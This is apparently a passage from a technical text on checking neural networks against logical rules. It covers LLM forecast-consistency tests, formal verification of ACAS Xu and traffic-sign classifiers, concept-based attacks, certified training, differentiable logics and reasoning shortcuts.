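Paleka and colleagues counted a value of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed on 58% of negation pairs based on questions from forecasting websites and on 52% of those based on news articles.

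To test whether consistency predicts accuracy, they compared several models' violations with their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 and −0.36, so the negation check alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

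A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rephrasing checks but provides no information, much like a detector whose concept models never find an arm. Using several kinds of check makes it harder for such a model to pass, but averaging the results can hide a decline on one check. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues to Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast. Violations fell by 15% overall, but negation violations rose by 46%.

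In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The researchers asked each model for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share's return falling in a certain range the next day. They calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked.

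In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, so a trader can bet a third of a dollar on each separate range and a third against the combined range, for a certain profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011 dollars.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A trader could make a profit of 0.2 from a model that gave a probability of 0.7 to both a statement and its negation. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

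Adding the irrelevant remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the questions made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent, and some remarks like this increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the inconsistency. Testers should therefore ask related questions in separate conversations if that is how people will use the model.

Extreme confidence can also make a model look consistent. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow never contradicts themselves. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found a milder form of this problem in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model had close to zero measured inconsistency, but it was almost completely certain of most of its answers. Testers can detect this by checking the model's calibration on questions with known answers.

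## Attacking and proving logical rules

The rule checks so far score a model on particular images or questions, so a rule that holds on all of them may still fail on another. Testers can use attacks and verifiers, as they do for local robustness, to find out whether any input in a region breaks a rule. The new difficulty is stating the rule in a form these programs accept.

### Rules for a collision-avoidance system

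This is easiest when the inputs and outputs already have names. Guy Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs, which are the distance ρ and direction θ to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among its 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

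Katz and colleagues stated ten properties. One is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input condition is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_other ≥ 960.

The output condition requires at least one of the four turns to score lower than "clear of conflict". The rule covers infinitely many situations. In all of them, the aircraft would meet within about a second if they were at the same altitude.

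The 2026 competition tested four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 cases in total. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The rule about oncoming aircraft fails for three networks, which the system uses when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for some time. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advice then, and Katz and colleagues left these networks out when they tested the rule. A counterexample can therefore mean that the rule needs an exception, just as a mannequin is an exception to "a body part belongs to a person".

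### Rules about several networks

VNN-LIB is the standard file format for such questions. A file describes a counterexample, and the verifier looks for an input that satisfies every condition in it. For the rule about oncoming aircraft, the file contains the five input conditions and four inequalities, one for each turn, that put the score for "clear of conflict" at or below the score for that turn. If no input satisfies them all, the rule is true.

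The first version of the format allowed only one network with a single input and a single output, so people checking more complicated properties had to build part of the property into the network. One benchmark in the competition compares an aircraft-taxiing controller's output with its input, so its designers changed the network to pass the input through to the output. The designers of a power-grid benchmark added sine and cosine calculations to their network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that testers who merge several networks into one no longer verify the files that run in the deployed system.

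The new version, which the 2026 competition already used, removes many of these limits. A file declares each network with the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. It can refer to a hidden layer by name and include several networks or several copies of one network.

A rule can compare two inputs by using two copies of the network. For example, it might require that the score for "clear of conflict" never gets worse when the other aircraft is further away and nothing else changes. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that differ only in distance, so the file declares the network twice and marks the second copy as equal to the first. Lower scores are better, so the file also adds the conditions ρ ≤ ρ′ and y < y′, where y and y′ are the two scores. The verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. The file can also mark two networks as isomorphic if they have the same layout but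 different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A rule might then require their outputs to stay close together.

The competition included a benchmark of each kind, each with 50 rules about ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues have not yet published descriptions of the exact rules. On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 46 rules and found counterexamples for the other four. On the monotonic benchmark, which concerns outputs that should only rise or only fall, all 50 rules had counterexamples, and four tools each found one for every rule. This benchmark therefore tests how well tools find pairs of inputs that break a rule, but not whether they can prove that a rule holds. The 50 failures may not all be dangerous, because a score can rise or dip slightly without changing the advice.

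### A second network as the definition of a stop sign

No one can write inequalities on pixels that describe a stop sign. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* puts a second network into the property instead. If f controls a car and g detects stop signs, the rule for every image x is:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The verifier treats f and g as one larger network with a shared input. It searches for an image where g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate".

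The researchers tried this on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using a modified version of the verifier Marabou. The networks were tiny. In the first test on traffic signs, the images had 16 by 16 pixels, the classifier had three hidden layers of 12 units, and the detector that defined a class had three hidden layers of five. There were three kinds of rule:

- If the detector finds a given class, the classifier outputs that class.
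- If an image resembles the training data, the classifier is confident in its answer. Here g is an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce typical images, and an image counts as typical if g reproduces it closely.
- The outputs of two separately trained networks differ by no more than a set amount.

The verifier timed out once in 2,200 tasks, each with a 30-minute limit. It proved the detector rule for all the traffic-sign networks and found counterexamples in all other cases.

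These proofs are surprising because the rule covers every possible input, including noise, and nothing in training made the classifier and the detector agree on noise. The researchers think the low resolution of the images is the reason. Another possibility is that some of the small detectors never output "yes", which would make the rule true for any classifier, so we would learn nothing about this one from the proof. The paper doesn't report the detectors' accuracy, but a tester can check for this possibility by using the verifier to search for an input that makes the detector output "yes".

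Without the autoencoder, counterexamples to the confidence rule for digits were often random noise, and the researchers could not find any that looked like the original data. They judged the counterexamples generated with the autoencoder to be much more meaningful.

A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of g, the network that defines the concept. If g fails to detect faded stop signs, the proof doesn't cover them, and the car may drive past one. If g classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the verifier may report a counterexample in which f correctly doesn't brake.

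High accuracy on test images doesn't prevent this second problem. The verifier searches all allowed images for a disagreement, and altering an image until g wrongly outputs "yes" can produce one. A detector that is right on 99% of photographs may still make such mistakes on images very close to many of them, so testers should check its local robustness before using it in a specification. Even if g was trained on different data, both networks may fail to detect the same rare sign, and the rule then still holds for images containing that sign.

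### Concepts from a vision-language model

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP for every concept, because training a separate network for each would take a lot of work. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors that point in similar directions when the picture and caption match. The average vector for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" can therefore serve as a concept vector for "metallic", without any labelled images.

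Their rules compare the strength of two concepts, for example:

if the classifier outputs "truck", then wheels > ears.

This means that the picture's vector must have a higher cosine similarity with "wheels" than with "ears".

To avoid having to verify CLIP's large image network, the researchers fit a linear map from the classifier's last hidden layer to CLIP's vectors. The map estimates CLIP's vector for a picture as z = Mw + d, where w is the list of activations. Cosine similarity is not linear, but each rule compares two similarities to the same z, so the length of z cancels out. Suppose the vector for "wheels" is (1, 0) and the vector for "ears" is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so "wheels > ears" means z₁ > 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, or z₁ > 2z₂, which is a linear condition on w. The classifier has only one linear layer after w, so a general-purpose solver could settle each rule in a few seconds.

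The classifier was a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into ten classes with 96.73% accuracy. The researchers used labels for 18 attributes to derive 522 comparisons that should hold, 72 of them for trucks. They first checked these on test photographs, where the truck comparisons usually held, except those involving the concept "text".

The method is fast because the solver examines only the last layer. It considers a box in latent space instead of a set of pictures. The box spans the range of each activation over the photographs that the classifier assigns to a class. It has the same weaknesses as the safeNLP boxes for sentences, so a proof about the box would not cover all pictures of trucks, even if CLIP represented every concept perfectly.

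Mangal and colleagues stress that their proofs are sound only relative to how they measure concepts. Their linear map from the ResNet's activations to CLIP's vectors captures about 79% of the variation in those vectors. In one example, the ResNet mistook a plane for a ship and CLIP recognised the plane, but the vector computed by the map was closest to "ship". A rule that uses this map may therefore hold only because the concept scores repeat the classifier's mistake.

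Dankworth and Schwalbe add that words can be ambiguous, that CLIP may be imprecise about concepts that look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon", and that simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers. All three problems could affect the stop-sign rule.

### Adding concept outputs to a network

If labelled examples of a concept are available, a linear concept model is a more direct solution. Its score s is a weighted sum of a hidden layer's activations plus a constant. Verifiers handle such sums in every layer, so the tester only has to add the score to the network as an extra output. With VNN-LIB 2.0, the tester can instead leave the network file unchanged and define the sum in the property file, referring to the hidden layer by name. However, a tool may accept the format without supporting references to hidden layers.

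The verifier doesn't need the sigmoid function that turns the score into a confidence. A confidence of at least 0.5 means that s ≥ 0, and a confidence of at least 0.8 means that s ≥ ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With a threshold of 0.5, a counterexample to "red and octagonal implies stop sign" is an image in the chosen region for which

s_red ≥ 0, s_octagonal ≥ 0, and y_k ≥ y_stop for some other class k.

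For a region around a photograph of a stop sign, this is the condition for a counterexample to local robustness plus two linear inequalities.

The two-input network from the explanation of verifiers shows the effect. Its margin is

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.37.

Suppose a positive margin means "stop sign", and a concept model for "octagonal" has the score

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1.

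For the input (1, 0.5), the margin m is 0.63 and s is 0.25, so the network outputs "stop sign" and the concept model finds an octagon. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.4, the network is not locally robust, because m is −0.17 at (1, 0.1). But s is −0.35 there, so the concept model no longer finds an octagon, and the rule "octagonal implies stop sign" still holds.

To prove the rule for every allowed input, the verifier can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

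- If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, then s = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1. Since x₁ is at most 1.4, s can only reach 0 if x₂ is at least 0.2. The margin is 2x₂ − 0.37, so it is at least 0.03 whenever the concept model finds an octagon.
- If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.37. This is at least 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.37 = 0.33.

The rule therefore holds throughout a region in which the class can change. This could give false reassurance, because the sign may still be octagonal when the concept model no longer detects an octagon. The tester should also use the verifier to check whether s stays positive throughout the region. If s stays positive and the rule holds, the class can't change either. If s doesn't stay positive, the rule holds for some images only because the concept model fails on them.

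Proving the pedestrian rule would require a verifier that can handle an object detector. One benchmark in the competition uses a small detector and requires that at least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 questions. A tester could add a concept score for "arm" at one position and require a box for a person there whenever the score is positive. But the benchmark's images are only 52 by 52 pixels, while the pedestrian detector works on high-resolution images.

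### Searching for a broken rule

Dankworth and Schwalbe propose a "concept-based property attack" on rules of this kind. It searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a rule α → β false, whereas an ordinary attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class. The condition α joins concepts with AND, the conclusion β joins classes with OR, and both can include negations. Any logical statement about the concepts and classes can be rewritten as a list of such rules that must all hold, so an attack only has to break one of them.

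Ordinary attacks are the special case in which α is always true. Any image that the network doesn't classify as a stop sign breaks the rule "true → stop sign". An attack aimed at a particular wrong answer, such as "no entry", searches for an image that breaks the rule "true → not no entry".

The new attack can also find errors that don't involve a change of class. To break the rule "not octagonal → not a stop sign", it searches for an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign but in which the concept model no longer detects an octagon.

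According to one of the paper's theorems, every successful attack on a logical rule is also a successful ordinary attack. To break "red and octagonal → stop sign", an image must make "red" and "octagonal" true and "stop sign" false, while in an ordinary attack it only has to make "stop sign" false. The set of successful outcomes for the new attack is therefore the same or smaller. Dankworth and Schwalbe call this a reduced search space and expect computational benefits from it.

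But a smaller set of successes doesn't reduce the computation the search needs, because the attack has to search the same images and fewer of them count as a success. The nearest success can't be closer, and it may be further away. In the two-input example, a change of 0.315 per input is enough to bring the margin to zero. If the concept model must still find an octagon, the change has to be 0.445, because x₂ has to fall to 0.185 and x₁ has to rise to 1.445 to compensate. Dankworth and Schwalbe think that concepts are probably easier to attack than the logic that connects them, which would make images that break a rule harder to find.

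The extra conditions are more likely to help a verifier, because it can discard a case once it has shown that the concepts are absent from it. In the example, the condition s ≥ 0 excluded every x₂ below 0.2. Dankworth and Schwalbe sketch a method that starts from the activations that satisfy the concept models and works backwards through the layers to the inputs that could produce them.

They say each step takes little computation, but ReLU layers make it difficult. For example, ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) ≥ 1 holds for (u, v) = (1, −10) and for (−10, 1), but not for their midpoint, (−4.5, −4.5). Linear inequalities that must all hold can't describe such a region, so the program has to divide it into pieces. In a layer with many units, the number of pieces can become very large, as can the number of cases in ordinary verification.

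To carry out the attack, a tester can use an existing gradient method and have it lower the rule's fuzzy truth value. The choice of logic matters here. Suppose the original image has confidences of 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.95 for "stop sign":

- In Łukasiewicz logic, the condition has a truth value of 0.7. This is well below 0.95, so the rule is completely true and stays so after any tiny change. The gradient is zero, and the search has no direction to follow.
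- In Gödel logic, the rule's truth value is 0.95, the same as the confidence in "stop sign". The search therefore starts like an ordinary attack and ignores the concepts.
- In product logic, the truth value is 0.964. The gradient leads the search to lower the confidence in "stop sign" and raise the confidences in both concepts.

The 2025 paper reports no experiments and presents the practical benefits as hypotheses. It outlines tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. A fair comparison would give the new attack and an ordinary attack the same amount of computation, then count how many images from each break the rule. If ordinary attacks often break the rule, the new attack adds little.

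### Proving a degree of truth

The proof for the two-input network used a threshold, so the concept was either present or absent. A tester may instead want to prove that a rule's fuzzy truth value is at least 0.8 for every image in a region. Exact methods for ReLU networks need functions that consist of linear pieces, and not all fuzzy operators do:

| Operation | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
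| AND, OR | Linear pieces | Linear pieces | Curved |
| Strong implication | Linear pieces | Linear pieces | Curved |
| Residuated implication | Linear pieces, but with a jump | Linear pieces | Curved, with a jump at (0, 0) |
| "For all" as the minimum or the mean | Linear pieces | Linear pieces | Linear pieces |

ReLU units can calculate any continuous, piecewise linear operation. For example, max(a, b) is b + ReLU(a − b), and min(a, b) is a − ReLU(a − b). Łukasiewicz AND is ReLU(a + b − 1), and Łukasiewicz implication is 1 − ReLU(a − b). A tester can therefore add a rule built from these operations to the end of the network as a few more units. Product logic, however, multiplies two quantities that each depend on the image. VNN-LIB 2.0 files can include multiplication, but Roy and colleagues don't require every tool to support it.

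The sigmoid function is also curved, but Gödel logic with strong implication gets around this. A higher score always means a higher confidence, so taking the minimum or maximum of the scores picks out the same concept as taking it of the confidences. Negation is also simple, because 1 minus the confidence for s is the confidence for −s. If "stop sign" also has its own sigmoid, the verifier can calculate the score of the whole rule as

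max(−s_red, −s_octagonal, s_stop).

The truth value is at least 0.8 everywhere if this score is always at least 1.39. Softmax is harder to handle this way, because each confidence depends on the scores of all the classes. Łukasiewicz and product logic add or multiply the confidences themselves, so the verifier has to bound the sigmoid. Tools such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT can do this. Gödel logic always gives the stop-sign rule the lowest truth value of the three logics, so a lower bound in Gödel logic is also valid in the other two.

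A rule may still fail when a threshold is applied to the confidences, even if a lower bound on its truth value has been proved. Suppose the confidences are 0.6 for "red", 0.6 for "octagonal" and 0.4 for "stop sign". The image breaks the rule at a threshold of 0.5 for each, but the rule's truth value is 0.4 in Gödel logic, 0.784 in product logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic. So a proof that the Łukasiewicz truth value is 1 for every image would not exclude this error. In product logic, the proved bound must be above 0.875, the truth value when all three confidences are 0.5. In Gödel logic, any bound above 0.5 is enough.

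A proof at a threshold also doesn't guarantee a high truth value. With confidences of 0.49 for "red", 0.99 for "octagonal" and 0.01 for "stop sign", the rule holds at the threshold because the sign doesn't count as red. Its truth value is only 0.51 to 0.53, depending on the logic, and a slightly higher confidence in "red" would break the rule.

The two kinds of proof therefore have different uses. A tester needs a proof at the threshold to rule out cases where the concept models find a red octagon but the classifier gives another answer. A bound on the truth value is more useful for a monitor. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the truth value falls below 0.6, a proved lower bound of 0.7 means that no change within the region can trigger the alarm.

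## Correcting a network that fails a check

A check can fail even when the network is right. When the pedestrian rule raises an alarm, the cause may be the rule itself, the concept model or a mask that doesn't line up with a box. It makes sense to find the cause first, then try the repair for it that takes the least work.

### Repairs in order of cost

Changing the rule is usually easiest. If a mannequin set off the alarm, the tester can add an exception for mannequins, although the program must be able to recognise them. If the concept model mistook a branch for an arm, the tester can retrain it on pictures of branches. Neither repair changes the network, so its accuracy figures and robustness proofs remain valid. But a tester who keeps adding exceptions may end up with a rule that no error violates, so the tester should check the new rule on images that did not prompt the change.

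If the network itself is at fault, its maker can add training data for the type of error found. EfficientDet missed people with slightly hidden faces, so its training set needs more pictures of such people. The maker should keep some of the new pictures for testing.

A monitor can filter the outputs instead. Suppose the traffic-sign classifier's confidences for a sign are again 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.3 for "stop sign". If the rule always holds, "stop sign" must have a probability of at least 0.7, so a filter could raise 0.3 to 0.7. This corrects the output if the concept models are right, but creates an error if the octagon is on a T-shirt. The filter keeps running, and keeps producing false alarms, for as long as the system is in use.

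Some researchers build such a filter into the network. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) lists several designs, such as CCN+, whose output layer satisfies given rules for every input. The guarantee covers the network's outputs, including any concept outputs, but outputs that satisfy the rules may still misdescribe the picture.

The most expensive repair is to retrain the network with the property in its loss, the number that training tries to reduce.

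### Adversarial and certified training

Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss near each image:

minimise the average of max L(x′), where x′ ranges over the ε-ball around x.

At each training step, an attack such as PGD searches for the altered image with the highest loss, and the program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that image. With ten PGD steps, each training step takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

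PGD can miss the worst image, so adversarial training may underestimate the worst loss. Certified training uses an upper bound on that loss instead. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the small network from the explanation of verifiers, the input (1, 0.5) has a margin of 0.63 and a loss of 0.43. If each input can change by up to 0.2, the smallest true margin is 0.23, which gives a loss of 0.58. Interval bounds guarantee only a margin of at least −0.17, so certified training uses a loss of 0.78. To reduce this loss, training has to find weights for which the interval bounds are tight. This makes later proofs easier but limits what the network can compute.

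Both methods reduce ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks built to resist attacks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than similar ordinary ones, and the networks that Kaulen trained for certification at a radius of 8/255 reached only about 57%.

### Turning a rule into a loss

A rule can enter the loss in a similar way. Its truth value is 1 when the network obeys it completely, so 1 minus the truth value measures the violation:

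total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (1 − truth value of the rule).

The weight λ sets how much the rule counts. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, found that λ had a large influence on the results and was difficult to tune. The rule term needs no image labels, so training can also use unlabelled images.

Let r, o and s be the confidences in "red", "octagonal" and "stop sign". In product logic with strong implication, the rule's loss is r × o × (1 − s), which is 0.504 for the sign above. Its slopes are 0.56 for r, 0.63 for o and −0.72 for s. Training therefore raises "stop sign" but also lowers "red" and "octagonal", because the rule is equally satisfied if the sign isn't a red octagon.

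The table shows what would happen if training could move the three confidences directly, in many tiny steps, until the rule's loss reached zero.

| Logic | First push on red, octagonal, stop sign | Final confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0, 0, +1 | 0.90, 0.80, 1.00 |
| Łukasiewicz | −1, −1, +1 | 0.77, 0.67, 0.43 |
| Product | −0.56, −0.63, +0.72 | 0.57, 0.39, 1.00 |

Gödel logic gives the best result here, but only because "stop sign" started above 0.2, which is 1 minus the lower concept confidence. If "stop sign" had started at 0.05, training would have changed only "octagonal", lowering it to 0. Product logic would also have lowered "octagonal" to 0. When the classifier gives a real stop sign a very low score, the rule's loss can therefore train it to stop detecting the octagon.

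With Łukasiewicz logic, the loss reaches zero while "stop sign" is still at 0.43 and both concepts are above 0.5, so the classifier breaks the rule at a threshold of 0.5.

Real training changes weights that affect many images at once, so it won't follow these paths exactly. The ordinary loss also helps by raising the "stop sign" confidence on labelled stop signs. A tester who trusts the concept models can also treat their outputs as constants when calculating the rule's gradient, which leaves "stop sign" as the only confidence that the rule pushes directly.

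### Which operators give usable gradients

Van Krieken and colleagues analysed these slopes for many fuzzy operators and found several common ones unsuitable for training. Residuated implication has a slope of zero whenever the conclusion is at least as true as the condition, which is the case for half of all possible pairs of values. In Gödel logic, training with this implication never lowers the network's confidence in the condition, so if the network has a confidence of 0.1 in "raven" and 0 in "black", training raises its confidence in "black".

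The quantifier "for all" causes more trouble. Łukasiewicz logic gives a non-zero slope for only one in n! combinations of n truth values, or about one in 3.6 million for ten values. With the minimum, training corrects only the worst case, which may be a genuine exception to the rule. The product works better, especially if we take its logarithm, which is a sum much like the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

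Training with Gödel logic can also get stuck. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", the gradient for a can change sign at a = 0.5, and training made the formula fully true from only 88.8% of random starting points. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes adding random noise at every training step as a remedy.

To test the operators, van Krieken and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. The rules related pairs of digits, for example "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". Training on the labels alone gave an accuracy of 95.18%. With strong implication, adding the rules raised accuracy to 96.5% in product logic, made almost no difference in Gödel logic (95.3%) and slightly lowered it in Łukasiewicz logic (94.9%). With residuated implication, product logic reached only 94.8%. The Yager t-norm, a less common operator, reduced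 accuracy to 77.7% with one setting of its parameter, so adding rules with a badly chosen logic can be much worse than training without them.

Product logic also did best in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), where networks learned digits from sums. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with product logic, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz logic and 82.9% with Gödel logic.

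### DL2 and quantitative linear logic

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a logic built for training. A true statement has the value 0, and the value rises without limit as the statement becomes more false. The comparison a ≤ b has the value max(0, a − b). AND adds the values of the statements it joins, and OR multiplies them.

DL2 has no separate operator for implication, so one has to write the stop-sign rule as "red is at most 0.5, or octagonal is at most 0.5, or stop sign is at least 0.5". The three parts have values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the loss is their product, 0.024. Small steps would end at about 0.85 for "red", 0.72 for "octagonal" and 0.50 for "stop sign". Both concepts stay above 0.5, but the loss reaches zero as soon as "stop sign" reaches the threshold, which leaves no safety margin.

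Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, try to avoid this with a logic called QLL. Its values run from minus infinity to plus infinity, and a rule holds at 0 or below. Training can therefore keep pushing after the network satisfies the rule. AND is a smoothed maximum:

(1/p) ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ).

With p = 5 and violations of 0.3 and 0.1, the larger violation receives 73% of the gradient and the smaller one 27%. An ordinary maximum would give all of it to the larger one.

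### Rule satisfaction and accuracy after training

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues trained networks on MNIST so that no output would change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3.

| Training | Accuracy | Property holds for random changes | Property holds under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

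DL2 and fuzzy logic resisted the attack about equally well, but fuzzy logic lowered accuracy by 13 points and DL2 by only 2.3. The ordinary network's scores also show that random tests provide little information about the worst case.

The same trial included a gliding drone's controller, which outputs a position between 0.181 and 0.193. One rule requires a moderate output when the drone is close to its planned path at a suitable angle. Under attack, the ordinary controller never satisfied this rule, while the controller trained with DL2 satisfied it in 95.31% of cases and those trained with four fuzzy logics in 83% to 86%. The typical output error rose from about 3% of the output range to about 9%.

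These scores come from attacks, so they may be too high. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues also ran the verifier Marabou, allowing it 30 seconds per question. In the table, "same class" means the correct digit keeps the highest score when pixels change by up to 0.2. "Clothing or footwear" means the network never scores footwear above the correct item of clothing, or clothing above the correct item of footwear, when pixels change by up to 0.1.

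| Property | Training | Accuracy | Holds under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same class | Product logic | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Same class | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% |
| Same class | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Clothing or footwear | Ordinary | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% |
| Clothing or footwear | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% |
| Clothing or footwear | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% |

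The attack found almost no violations in the network trained with product logic, but Marabou could not prove that the rule held in any of the cases it checked. It found counterexamples in 99.5% of them and left 0.5% undecided. The attack probably missed these counterexamples because a fuzzy loss becomes flat once the network satisfies the rule, which leaves no gradient to follow. Training used the same kind of search, so it could not correct errors that the search never found.

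QLL had the highest share of proofs for three of the four properties in the paper's main results and tied for first on the fourth. Networks trained with QLL were between 0.1 and 2.2 points less accurate than those trained ordinarily. QLL's results varied widely, and the 46.0% figure has a standard deviation of 23.2 points over five training runs. The paper also reports one result inconsistently, as 97.4% in the introduction and 87.2% in the results table. QLL's advantage was small on a harder task, where the network had to recognise the visible faces of a die without reporting two opposite ones. Marabou proved this rule for 14.7% of the images with QLL, compared with 6.2% after ordinary training. The networks and images were small, and Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative.

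### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy a rule perfectly even when its concepts have the wrong meaning. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In their example, a car learns when to stop from the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" and from training labels that are only "stop" or "go". The car can get every label right while counting pedestrians as red lights, because both require it to stop. If the same concepts are later used in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might also ignore pedestrians.

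The stop-sign rule allows the same failure. Suppose a classifier has outputs for "red" and "octagonal", but its training labels say only whether a sign is a stop sign. A fixed rule gives the answer "stop sign" exactly when both outputs are true. If the network swaps the two concepts, the answers stay the same:

| Sign | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
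| Stop sign | Red, octagonal | Red, octagonal | Stop sign |
| Round red sign | Red, not octagonal | Not red, octagonal | Other |
| Grey octagon | Not red, octagonal | Red, not octagonal | Other |
| Round blue sign | Not red, not octagonal | Not red, not octagonal | Other |

No amount of data of this kind can reveal the swap, which causes errors only when someone uses the concepts for something else. If an engineer adds the rule "any octagonal sign is a stop sign, even if its colour has faded", the car will stop at round red signs and drive past faded stop signs.

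The swap is one of many shortcuts. A stop sign must produce "red, octagonal", but each of the other three kinds of sign can produce any of the three remaining combinations. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every label right, only one of which also gets every color and shape right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such cases to symmetries in the rules. In one of its examples, a network that learns digits from sums can swap 1 and 2 without breaking any constraint.

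A simpler shortcut is to make the rule's condition false. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* tests for this by training a network without labelled sixes. The network has to learn them from the rule that if an image is a nine when rotated, it is a six. It can satisfy this rule by never calling the rotated image a nine, without learning to recognise a six. The paper therefore reports separately how often the network avoids "nine" and how often it correctly answers "six".

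Shortcuts also undermine formal proofs. A proof that "the car always stops for a pedestrian" can't be trusted if the network's "pedestrian" output means something else (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*).

### How well the remedies work

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts that each remedy leaves. Applied to the four kinds of sign, their conditions give these results:

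| Remedy | Ways to get every label right |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Reconstruction: the network must be able to rebuild the picture, so different kinds of sign need different concepts | 6 |
| A second task: recognise signs that are red but not octagonal | 4 |
| Reconstruction and the second task | 2 |
| Both, plus concept labels for grey octagons | 1 |

The second task rules out the swap of "red" and "octagonal", which reconstruction alone still allows. The count assumes that the network treats all signs of one kind alike, but real networks can make more varied mistakes, such as classifying large grey octagons correctly and small ones incorrectly.

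In experiments on four data sets, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased training sets, and no remedy that worked in every case. Labelling the concepts directly is the most reliable remedy but also the most expensive. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs fewer labels because it compares each image with a prototype, a typical example of each concept. With one labelled example per concept, the average F1 score for concepts rose from 4% to 96% on an arithmetic task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on the Kand-Logic benchmark. The theoretical argument for the method assumes that examples of the same concept lie close together in latent space, which is more plausible for digits than for arms in street scenes. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues still regard finding effective remedies without expensive labelling as an open problem.

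### Checking the retrained network

The concept models in Schwalbe's method learn from labelled arms and eyes, so they start with roughly the right meaning. But Dankworth and Schwalbe warn that retraining the network may destroy the added concept outputs, because the concept models' weights no longer fit if the hidden layer's activations change. They suggest keeping the layers below the concept models fixed, or retraining the network and the concept models together or in turn. The first option protects the concept outputs, but retraining then can't correct anything in the fixed layers.

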